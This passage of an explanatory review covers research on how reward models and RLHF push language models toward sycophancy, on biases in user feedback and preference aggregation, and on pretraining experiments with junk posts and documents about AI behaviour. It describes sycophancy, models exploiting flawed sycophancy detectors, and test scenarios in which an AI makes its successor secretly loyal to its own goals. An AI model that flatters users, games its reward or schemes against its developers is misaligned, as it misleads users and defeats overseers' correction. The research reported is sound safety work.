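This protection weakens as the pressure rises. If every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction, m₁/m₀ equals e^β. When β is about 0.4, the ratio is 1.5, which is the factor by which the odds of agreement grew in both examples. At a β of 3.9 the ratio is 49, which is enough to raise agreement from 2% to 50%.

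Under weak pressure, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so whether agreement rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing replies or corrections have the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few replies with very high scores can matter more than the averages. Shapira and colleagues show this with a case in which all agreeing replies score 1, while corrections usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose that 1% of corrections score 5 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.05, and that the base model agrees 40% of the time. When β is 0.5, agreement rises to 50%. When β is 2, it falls to 2%, because almost all replies are now the high-scoring corrections that were rare in the base model.

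The effect also reverses under best-of-N sampling, but only after many more draws. In the same case, agreement is 91% with 16 draws and 5% with 500, when the sample nearly always includes one of the excellent corrections. Agreement can also fall under light pressure and rise under strong pressure if a few flattering replies score extremely well, even though corrections score higher on average. A developer who tests under light pressure may therefore wrongly predict the effect of heavier training.

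### From raters' preferences to rewards

Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias only on pairs made up of an agreeing reply and a correction, because only these pairs can teach the reward model which kind people prefer. For each pair, they convert the probability P that a rater picks the agreeing reply to log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). The bias, B, is the average of these log-odds.

In the usual reward model, the difference between two replies' scores is the predicted log-odds that a person will choose the first over the second. If people's choices fit that pattern, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the average reward gap between replies that agree with a false belief and replies that correct it equals B.

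Suppose that raters pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time in every such pair. The reward gap is then log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and at a β of 1 the ratio m₁/m₀ is 1.5, as in the example above. Agreement rises from 40% to 50%. At a β of 5, it reaches 84%, so a mild preference among raters can produce a model that agrees far more often than the 60% of the time that raters chose agreement.

Agreeing replies can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose that 90% of agreeing replies each beat corrections 70% of the time, while the remaining 10% endorse claims so absurd that they win only once in ten thousand comparisons. Agreement then wins 63% of comparisons overall, but the average reward difference, B, is −0.16 because the near-certain losses have extreme log-odds.

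Real choices don't fit the pattern perfectly. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four replies in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that the gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on these pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1, a 60% preference for agreement guarantees a positive gap when the average error is one percentage point, but not when it is four.

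Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same false belief. Because raters may share the belief, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as when a chatbot collects ratings from its users.

### How often the reward favours agreement

To test whether actual reward models have such gaps, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing tests, including 1,000 from TriviaQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. In others, the user expressed doubt about the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

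For each prompt, researchers generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to correct it. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the replies. The correcting replies had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing replies had the higher average on 30–40% of them. That share was similar across the reward models and sets of questions, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

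Part of the measured gap may reflect style. The instruction to support the user also told the model not to admit that the user could be wrong, which probably made those replies sound more confident. Reward models tend to score confident replies higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five reward models picked the correct answer 22.6% less often, on average, when it came with an expression of doubt.

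Fein and colleagues also measured agreement in a way that depends less on style. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The highest rate came from an older model, but one of the newer ones reached 58%. This is good evidence that reward models favour agreement with false beliefs, since these models had scored the right answer highest without the user's suggestion.

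Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the gaps predict how behaviour changes. They split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average reward, then applied best-of-N sampling to a separate 8-billion-parameter model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The best-of-N formula is a mathematical identity, so the experiment couldn't have refuted it. The result supports using average reward gaps, measured on one model's instructed replies, to predict the direction of change in another model's ordinary replies, though the experiment didn't check the size of the change.

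A version of this model that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the model itself. This is weaker evidence, because it involves one pair of models and doesn't tie the increase in sycophancy to the measured gaps.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for the optimisation step. Among all the models that endorse false beliefs no more often than the base model, they look for the one closest to π*, as measured by KL divergence. They prove that there is exactly one, and that ordinary training finds it if the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of each reply that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

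λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

In the first example, with a β of 1, λ is log 1.5, or 0.41. The penalty divides the weight of every agreeing reply by 1.5 and returns agreement to 40%. If the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. The penalty doesn't change the odds between any two agreeing replies or any two corrections, so training still favours the clearer, better-written replies within each group.

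The guarantee only prevents an increase. If the base model endorses a false belief 40% of the time, the trained model will still do so 40% of the time. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty keeps only the average rate of agreement at the base model's level, so agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

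To apply the penalty, a developer must know which prompts convey false beliefs and which replies endorse them. Trivia questions have an answer key, but if a user says that their colleagues are plotting against them, the developer usually can't know whether this is true. Replies can also endorse a belief without stating it, for example by mentioning only the facts that support it. An automatic detector will make mistakes on such replies, and training may teach the model to exploit these mistakes.

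Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a simple classifier on about 400 examples to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked a language model for comments on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked or disliked each one, and kept the reply with the highest reward out of up to 32. With the original reward, from a model called UltraRM, the comments depended more on the user's opinion as the number of replies to choose from grew, while with the penalty they depended on it less.

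Such penalties can have side effects. Fein and colleagues tried to remove agreement with users from their reward models by deleting the associated direction in the models' internal activity. They could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised reply length while training a 3-billion-parameter model. Its replies became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, which did not happen without the penalty.

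The minimal penalty could cause a similar substitution. It changes the balance between agreeing replies and corrections, so it also changes any trait that is more common in one than the other. For example, if corrections tend to be blunter, the penalty will make the model blunter too. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of replies can't show whether a penalty has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, so developers have to examine the trained model's own replies.

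### The Starling exception

Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Papadatos and Freedman tested, reduced sycophancy without any penalty. Its developers used it to further train an existing language model, OpenChat-3.5. According to Zhu, Frick and colleagues in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, the preferences came from GPT-4's rankings of replies, not from people.

When Papadatos and Freedman used Starling-RM to choose among OpenChat's comments on 100 poems, the user's opinion clearly had less influence as the number of comments to choose from increased. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that this kind of sycophancy increased when they optimised replies against the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, although some other kinds decreased. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided the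 problem because it learned from GPT-4's judgements rather than human ones, or because it was too small to learn to favour sycophancy. They doubt the first explanation because GPT-4 was itself sycophantic.

The decrease is compatible with the theory, under which optimisation can reduce sycophancy when less sycophantic replies get higher rewards. But nobody reported Starling-RM's reward gaps on these prompts, so the result doesn't confirm the theory. The experiment also falls outside the narrow definition of sycophancy, because liking a poem isn't a false belief, but the covariance theorem applies to any trait, including how positive a comment is.

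The language model trained against Starling-RM was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat, even though best-of-N sampling with the same reward model had reduced sycophancy. The difference may be noise. If it is real, a few flattering replies with very high scores could have caused it, because reinforcement learning responds to the size of a reward and best-of-N sampling only to its rank. Habits learned on other prompts could also have carried over to comments on poems, a possibility the theory excludes by treating each prompt separately. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

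### Sycophancy without biased comparisons

A more recent experiment poses a bigger problem for the claim that the reward gap comes from raters' bias. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objected to its answer to a factual question. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

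An AI judge found that the preferred replies in the pairs endorsed the user's view slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred reply only 10.6% of the time. If these comparisons determined the reward gap, training should have made the model less sycophantic.

The increase seems to have come from the models that wrote the replies. In about half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the preferred replies and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. The large model gave in to users' objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models with different pairs of writers, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. When they swapped the labels,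 making the small model's replies the preferred ones, the trained model gave in 0.6% of the time.

The trained model apparently learned to resemble the large model in general, including its tendency to give in, even though the replies it learned from hardly ever showed that tendency. This is consistent with the exponential formula, because direct preference optimisation has an implicit reward that could have favoured giving in. But it shows that a reward gap can arise even when the comparisons contain no preference for agreement. The theorem about raters excludes this possibility because it assumes unlimited comparisons for every prompt, so the reward on one prompt doesn't depend on comparisons from others. Removing raters' bias towards agreement would therefore not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

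## Whose preferences count when feedback is unevenly sampled

The theorems about sycophancy take raters' preferences as given. In practice, a reward model learns only from the people who happen to give feedback, and only about the replies they see. Either kind of selection can change the learned reward, even if everyone judges honestly.

### Who gives feedback

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies and 700 of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate a reply 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users 3% of the time. The developer receives 7 positive ratings and 9 negative ones, so only 44% of the ratings are positive, although 70% of the replies satisfied the user. A million replies would bring 7,000 positive and 9,000 negative ratings, which is still 44%, so collecting more ratings would make the developer more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

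If dissatisfied users were three times as likely as satisfied ones to rate every kind of reply, the developer could still tell which kind was better. Replies that satisfy 70% of users would show 44% satisfaction, and replies that satisfy 60% would show 33%. But people may complain less about some kinds of reply than others. For example, a friendly style might satisfy only 60% of users, but those it disappoints might rate no more often than those it pleases. It would then show its true 60% satisfaction and look better than the style that satisfies 70% but shows 44%.

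Some people also rate far more often than others, whatever they think of the reply. If a tenth of users rate five times as often as everyone else, they supply 36% of the ratings. Suppose these frequent raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 80% of the time, and other users do so 45% of the time. Users as a whole choose agreement 48.5% of the time, but 57.5% of the recorded choices are for agreement. Under the exponential formula with an optimisation pressure of 5, training on the recorded choices raises the model's rate of agreement from 40% to 75%. Training on an even sample of users would lower it to 33%.

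### One score for people who disagree

A reward model gives each reply a single score, however much people disagree about it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every reply, the fitted scores rank replies by their average win rate against the replies sampled for comparison. This ranking follows a voting method called the Borda rule. The training loss is lowest when each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Because the predicted rate rises with the score, a reply that wins more often must have a higher score.

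If everyone had the same tastes and chose in the way the reward model assumes, a better reply would have a better chance of winning against any opponent, so the choice of opponents wouldn't affect the ranking. When people disagree, a reply can do well against one opponent and badly against another, so its average win rate depends on how often it faces each one.

Weights on pairs of replies don't cancel the way weights on prompts can, because a reward model that gives each reply one score can't match the win rates of every pair when people disagree. The sampling weights determine which pairs it gets wrong.

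### Near-duplicate replies

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which copying one reply changes which of the others scores highest. Three groups, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, rank replies a, b and c differently. Overall, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. Before any reply is copied, a gets the highest reward because its average win rate is 53%, compared with 50% for b and 47% for c, counting a reply's comparison with itself as a tie.

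Suppose the developer adds an exact copy of c. Nobody's opinion has changed, but a and b now each have two opponents with c's wording instead of one. This lowers a's average win rate to 51%, because a usually loses to c, and raises b's to 53.5%, because b usually beats c. Response b therefore gets the highest reward.

A developer can merge exact copies, but language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues call these approximate clones and prove that standard reward training isn't robust to them. Adding a reply can substantially change the rewards of the others, however closely it resembles an existing one.

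Their remedy gives each reply a weight equal to the share of all possible replies that lie closer to it than to any other reply in the data. The loss on each comparison is then multiplied by the weights of both replies. Suppose possible replies fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain replies at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the reply at (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) leaves the original with 0.025 and gives the new one 0.395. Together they have 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original alone, so the other two replies lose little weight.

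Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to play three types of rater, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. With standard training, romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but art had the highest after the team added near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The team designed the test to demonstrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often near-duplicates distort real reward models.

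Halpern and colleagues point out that the remedy also depends on how the developer measures the distance between replies. The proof assumes that people value nearby replies similarly. "Muscle can turn into fat" and "muscle can't turn into fat" are almost the same text, so a distance measure could treat a false claim and its correction as near-duplicates.

### How much users can lose

Comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose everyone in one population values reply b 0.69 points more than reply a on the reward scale, so they choose b two thirds of the time. In a second population, half the people value b 6.9 points more than a, and the rest value it 0.69 points less. The second population as a whole also chooses b two thirds of the time, but it values b 3.1 points more than a on average. Procaccia and colleagues use a pair of populations like these to prove that no method can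 reliably recover average rewards from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can cost. In their model, each user gives each reply a utility between 0 and 1. A user prefers reply x to reply y with probability

σ(η · (u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here u is the user's utility, and η is how reliably users choose the reply they value more. When η is 4.6, a user picks a worthless reply over a perfect one 1% of the time.

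A method's distortion compares the model it produces with the best model within a set KL divergence of the base model, where "best" means having the highest average utility. Distortion is the best model's average utility divided by that of the method's model, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that users may get only a fifth of the utility they could have had.

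The bounds depend on the method and on how the developer samples the pairs:

| Method | Replies drawn independently, no KL limit | Replies drawn independently, with a KL limit | Pairs drawn in any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward training (RLHF) | at least about η, at most of order η² | at least exponential in η | no upper bound |
| Nash learning | about η/2 | about η/2 | about η/2 |

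The entries with η/2 and the lower bound of about η are approximations for large η. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

Nash learning compares replies without scoring them, and looks for a model whose replies win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted model. The other models include the one with the highest average utility, so the chosen model's average utility can't be too far below that maximum. Gölz and colleagues quantify this by bounding the curve σ with straight lines, which converts a win rate of one half into a limit on the ratio of the two average utilities. The exact limit is (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)), or 2.34 when η is 4.6. They also prove that no method can guarantee a lower ratio if each user makes only one comparison.

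### Why the choice of pairs matters so much

The proof of exponential distortion uses three replies, and its idea can be illustrated with ordinary numbers. Suppose η is 4.6 and 96% of users give reply c a utility of 1, reply a 0.22 and reply b 0. The remaining 4% give b a utility of 1 and both a and c 0. Average utility is then 0.96 for c, 0.21 for a and 0.04 for b. If users compared a with b directly, they would choose a 70% of the time.

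But suppose the developer draws c 200 times as often as a or b, perhaps because a stronger model wrote it. Nearly every comparison that involves a or b is then against c, and both usually lose. Reply a wins 4.6% of its comparisons with c, and b wins 4.9% because the small group that likes b almost always picks it. The fitted reward is therefore higher for b than for a.

This would do no harm if the model could learn to produce c, which has the highest reward and the highest utility. But suppose the base model almost never produces c, produces a and b equally often, and can't move far under the KL limit. Training then mostly shifts probability between a and b, and the model ends up almost always producing b. Users get an average utility of 0.04, about a fifth of the 0.21 they could have had. When η is 10, a group of 0.02% of users can cause the same reversal, and average utility is then about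 500 times lower than it could have been.

Distortion has no upper bound when the developer can also choose which replies are compared with each other. Gölz and colleagues construct a chain of replies in which each narrowly beats the one before it but has a lower average utility. Suppose three equally large groups all give the first reply a utility of 0.333. The second reply gives one group 0 and the other two 0.490 each. With η at 4.6, the second reply wins 50.7% of comparisons with the first, even though its average utility is only 0.326. Each further step takes all the utility from whichever group has the most and gives each of the other groups a little less than half of it.

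If the developer nearly always compares neighbouring replies in the chain, the fitted rewards rise along the chain and training favours the last reply. That reply's average utility approaches zero as the chain grows. Comparing the last reply with the first more often would reveal this loss of utility. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots by users' choices, fits the same kind of model and oversamples new and highly ranked chatbots. They don't estimate how much this distorts the rankings.

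These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that real preference data come close to them. The exponential result holds only when users compare replies that differ greatly from those the base model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the base model itself supplies the replies, which is a common way to collect comparisons.

Nash learning avoids the worst losses, but its guarantee covers the average utility of the people who make the comparisons. If a tenth of users supply 36% of the comparisons, those users still get 36% of the weight. Near-duplicates can also change its result. Halpern and colleagues report that exact copies don't affect the underlying voting rule, but approximate copies can, however close they are.

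### Correcting sparse ratings

Importance correction would require the response rates, which can't be determined from the ratings alone. The 7 positive and 9 negative ratings in the first example fit 70% satisfaction if satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 3%. They fit 44% satisfaction equally well if everyone rates 1.6% of the time, and they also fit 90% satisfaction if satisfied users rate 0.8% of the time and dissatisfied users 9%.

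Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to narrow this down by adding rough assumptions about how users respond. Their method sorts conversations into topics and estimates three quantities for each: the share of good replies, the response rate of satisfied users and the response rate of dissatisfied users. The hierarchical Bayesian model starts from a stated range of plausible values and uses data from other topics to inform its estimates for topics with few ratings. It then averages across topics, weighting each by its share of all conversations rather than its share of ratings.

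They tested it on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and replies with quality scores from GPT-4. They took 20,000 replies, sorted the prompts into 18 topics and dropped about half the data because it fitted no topic. They treated a reply as good if it scored 7 or more out of 10, which 62.5% of the remaining replies did. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated some topics more often than others and bad replies more often than good ones.

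When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, the raw ratings gave a quality estimate of 26%. Correcting only for differences in response rates between topics raised the estimate to 38%, but left the bias from dissatisfied users responding more often within a topic. The full method estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. As the maximum ratio of response rates rose from 1 to 30, the full method's error stayed between 4 and 13 percentage points, while the raw average's error grew from 2.5 to 43 points.

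When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the correction made the estimate worse, missing by 12.5 points, because it assumes that dissatisfied users probably respond more. It also depends heavily on its starting assumptions that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. Versions with weaker assumptions about this difference in response rates, or none, missed by 22 to 33 points in the main test.

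The test favoured these assumptions. The simulation drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from 2% to 12%, so they averaged exactly the 7% that the method assumed. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers can estimate such values from the numbers of positive and negative ratings they receive. But those numbers depend on quality as well as response rates, so the developer has to guess the quality first. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest a guess of 50% with wide margins for error.

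The simulated users also rated 16.7% of replies, compared with 0.5% to 5% in the deployed systems that Morandi and Viswanathan cite and a reaction rate of about 0.1% that Meta has reported. In 50 simulations, the method's intervals always contained the true value, but they were typically 40 points wide. Intervals that wide can show a developer that raw ratings may be badly wrong, but not whether a new version of a chatbot is slightly better than the last. The method also estimates only average quality, so using it to correct a reward model would require a further step that the experiment didn't test.

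### Raters who share working conditions

Developers can avoid non-response by paying people to compare replies, but paid raters may share a bias that comes from their work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material, heavy workloads and poor support could change what raters prefer, and that strained raters might favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation.

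Suppose raters make 20% of their comparisons under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the validating reply by 15 percentage points. The average shift is 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points, which would turn an even split into 53% for the validating reply. The reward gap between the two replies is then 0.12. With an optimisation pressure of 5, a model that gave the validating reply half the time would give it 65% of the time. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not reduce the shift.

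Shared conditions also make it harder to measure preferences precisely. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, the usual survey formula divides the sample size by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem, because a shared bias can make them agree more.

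These values are all illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect as a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review harmful posts, rather than from people who compare chatbot replies. Researchers could test the hypothesis by checking whether the same rater's preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, but outsiders seldom have the necessary records.

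### What automated judges miss

Replacing human feedback with an automated judge would remove these sampling problems, but it could also discard information that only users have. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this on 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user objected to a reply or asked for a change. They first removed objections that reflected only personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. Two language models then revised each reply, once with the user's feedback and once without.

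The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53% with the feedback. For cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the team then asked a strong language model to choose the better revision. It chose the one with the fix in only 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

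These figures are uncertain because another automated judge decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's. A second experiment provides better evidence. The team planted known errors in good replies to difficult prompts, and the automated verdicts agreed closely with human ones. Feedback that explained the correction raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96%. When only the revision made with feedback had removed the error, the judge preferred that revision 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. Telling the models only that something was wrong also helped them fix more errors.

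Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of individual replies and did not train a model on the feedback. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but the experiment also used written objections, which contain much more information than a thumbs-down. Their result is compatible with severe selection bias, because a complaint can correctly identify an error even if the person complaining is nothing like the average user. A developer can use these complaints to find faults, but needs a more representative sample to judge how common the faults are or how much weight to give them in training.

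## Pretraining experiments that change the share of one kind of text

Two recent studies changed the share of one kind of text in pretraining. In one, researchers trained existing models further on posts from Twitter (now X). In the other, researchers trained models from scratch and added documents about how AI systems behave. The text changed the models' behaviour in both studies, but the size of the change depended heavily on the comparison group and on when in training the text appeared.

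### Short, popular posts

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trivial, attention-grabbing posts make a model worse at unrelated tasks. It used about a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, a junk post has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined, while a control post has more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Under the quality definition, GPT-4o mini labelled each post as junk or high-quality, with conspiracy theories, clickbait and lifestyle boasts counting as junk. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

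The team used 1.22 million tokens of junk and the same amount of control text, the most available under the engagement definition. They continued pretraining four chat models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B) on the posts for three passes, then gave each model supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 general instructions. For the dose-response test, the team mixed junk and control posts in five proportions.

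The results for Llama 3 8B are below. The science questions come from ARC-Challenge, a school-level test, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The word task comes from RULER, which tests how well models handle long texts, and requires finding the most common words in a long list. The psychopathy score is the percentage of answers that fit the trait in multiple-choice scenarios. The base model had the same fine-tuning but was not trained on any posts.

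| Junk definition and test | Base model | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement: science questions | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Engagement: common words | 91.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Engagement: psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Quality: science questions | 77.2 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| Quality: common words | 91.8 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.7 | 68.2 |

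Accuracy on the science questions fell with every increase in junk under the engagement definition, but under the quality definition it fell only when junk made up all of the data. The evidence for a gradual effect therefore comes almost entirely from the engagement definition. The other three models' accuracy on the science questions fell less, by 3.9 to 6.7 points from no junk to all junk.

The all-junk Llama model missed 501 science questions. On about three quarters of them, it gave an answer with no reasoning, although it was prompted to think step by step.

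### Shortness or popularity

The engagement definition combines shortness with popularity, so Xing and colleagues also tested each property separately. Training on popular posts instead of unpopular ones lowered accuracy on the science questions by 16.6 points, while training on short posts instead of long ones lowered it by 10.0. On RULER as a whole, length had a slightly larger effect (16.9 points, against 13.7 for popularity). Training on short posts also made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests, raising its risk score by 28.6 points out of 100, compared with 6.4 for popular posts.

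The training text doesn't include like counts, so a post's popularity can affect a model only through the post's content and style. Xing and colleagues found that the short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the long, unpopular ones, but had equally varied vocabulary and fewer duplicates. Anger or negativity might therefore explain part of the harm, but the team didn't test either separately.

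Matching the number of tokens also made the numbers of posts very unequal. A set of 1.22 million tokens holds at least 42,000 posts of under 30 tokens, but at most about 12,000 posts of over 100 tokens. The all-junk model was therefore trained on more than three times as many text endings, which could itself have taught it to answer briefly.

### Changes without any junk

The control posts also changed the models, sometimes by a lot. Training on control posts alone raised Llama's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half the increase from training on junk alone, which raised it to 75.7. Llama's score was lower after training on 50% junk than after training on control posts alone. Qwen2.5 7B's score never exceeded 2.6, and Qwen3 4B's fell from 21.5 to 2.1 after training on junk. The evidence that junk makes models more psychopathic therefore comes largely from Llama.

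The measured effect of junk on reasoning also depends on the control. When Xing and colleagues trained Llama on the same amount of ordinary web text from C4, a cleaned public collection, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 77.2% to 66.6%, about half the drop that junk caused. Randomly chosen posts lowered it to 66.8%. The long, unpopular posts used as the control did the least harm, so accuracy after junk was 14.9 points lower than the control but 9.4 points lower than after ordinary web text.

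On RULER, Llama scored 90.3 after web text, 76.4 after random posts and 71.0 after junk. Random posts were almost as harmful as junk on this test, perhaps because about half of all posts in the collection have 30 tokens or fewer. Together, these comparisons are good evidence that retraining on short posts makes Llama worse at handling long texts, but weaker evidence that popular posts especially harm reasoning, because each result comes from a single training run.

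The effect also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. With a rate ten times smaller, the gap on RULER between all-junk and control training shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3, but the gap on science questions answered without written reasoning hardly changed, from 4.6 points to 4.1. A much larger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, lost about 5 points on those questions after training on junk, but the team reported no control group for it, so retraining on any text might have caused some of the loss.

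### Attempts at repair

Xing and colleagues tried several ways to restore the all-junk Llama. When it criticised and rewrote its own answers, it made more errors than before. When GPT-4o mini supplied the criticism, after six rounds Llama skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the base model did, although the stronger model may have done some of the reasoning for it.

Further training repaired only part of the damage. Increasing instruction fine-tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples worked better than further pretraining on clean web text, but the best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the base model on the science questions and 9 points below it on RULER. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. The base model is a demanding standard, though, since the control model also finished 5 points below it on the science questions. Some of the damage was also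 easy to reverse. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning on the first 5,000 instructions raised the all-junk model's RULER score from 29.6 to 71.8, so much of the initial drop was probably in the model's ability to follow instructions.

### Documents about how AI behaves

Changing the text from the start of pretraining takes much more compute. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20,000 GPU-hours for each, to test whether training on text about misbehaving AI teaches a model to misbehave.

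They tested this with 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a difficult situation and offer it two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is how often a model picks the bad action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the rest from a textbook.

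For each article question, the team had language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses the good action, and about as many in which it chooses the bad one. The documents include news reports, research papers and science fiction. The team generated none for the textbook questions, so that it could test whether any effect would carry over to them.

Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. For two of the models, the team added synthetic documents equal to about 1% of both stages. For another, they used keywords to filter out most text about AI. This removed 9.3% of the web text, which they replaced by repeating some of the rest. In further versions, they added documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

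All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The last column gives the results after this post-training, with a prompt that describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
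| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned documents at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned documents at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |

Before post-training, adding aligned documents throughout pretraining lowered the rate of bad choices on article questions from 45% to 9%, but adding the same amount of misaligned documents raised it only to 51%. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its text would have changed much more in the second case. If 45% of the relevant text originally showed bad choices, adding four times as much text about good choices would lower that share to 9%, while adding the same amount about bad choices would raise it to 89%.

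The two-option format may account for some of this. The team presented each question with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, so its 45% may reflect some guessing as well as expectations about AI, which makes the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models harder to interpret. But guessing can't explain the 74% that resulted from adding misaligned documents at the very end, so the documents can teach a model to pick the bad action.

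Late documents had a larger effect before post-training, even though the models saw only about a tenth as many of them. The formulas for sampling weights don't depend on the order of the examples, so they can't predict this difference. A developer who knows only the overall share of a kind of text could badly misjudge its influence.

### How closely the documents match the test

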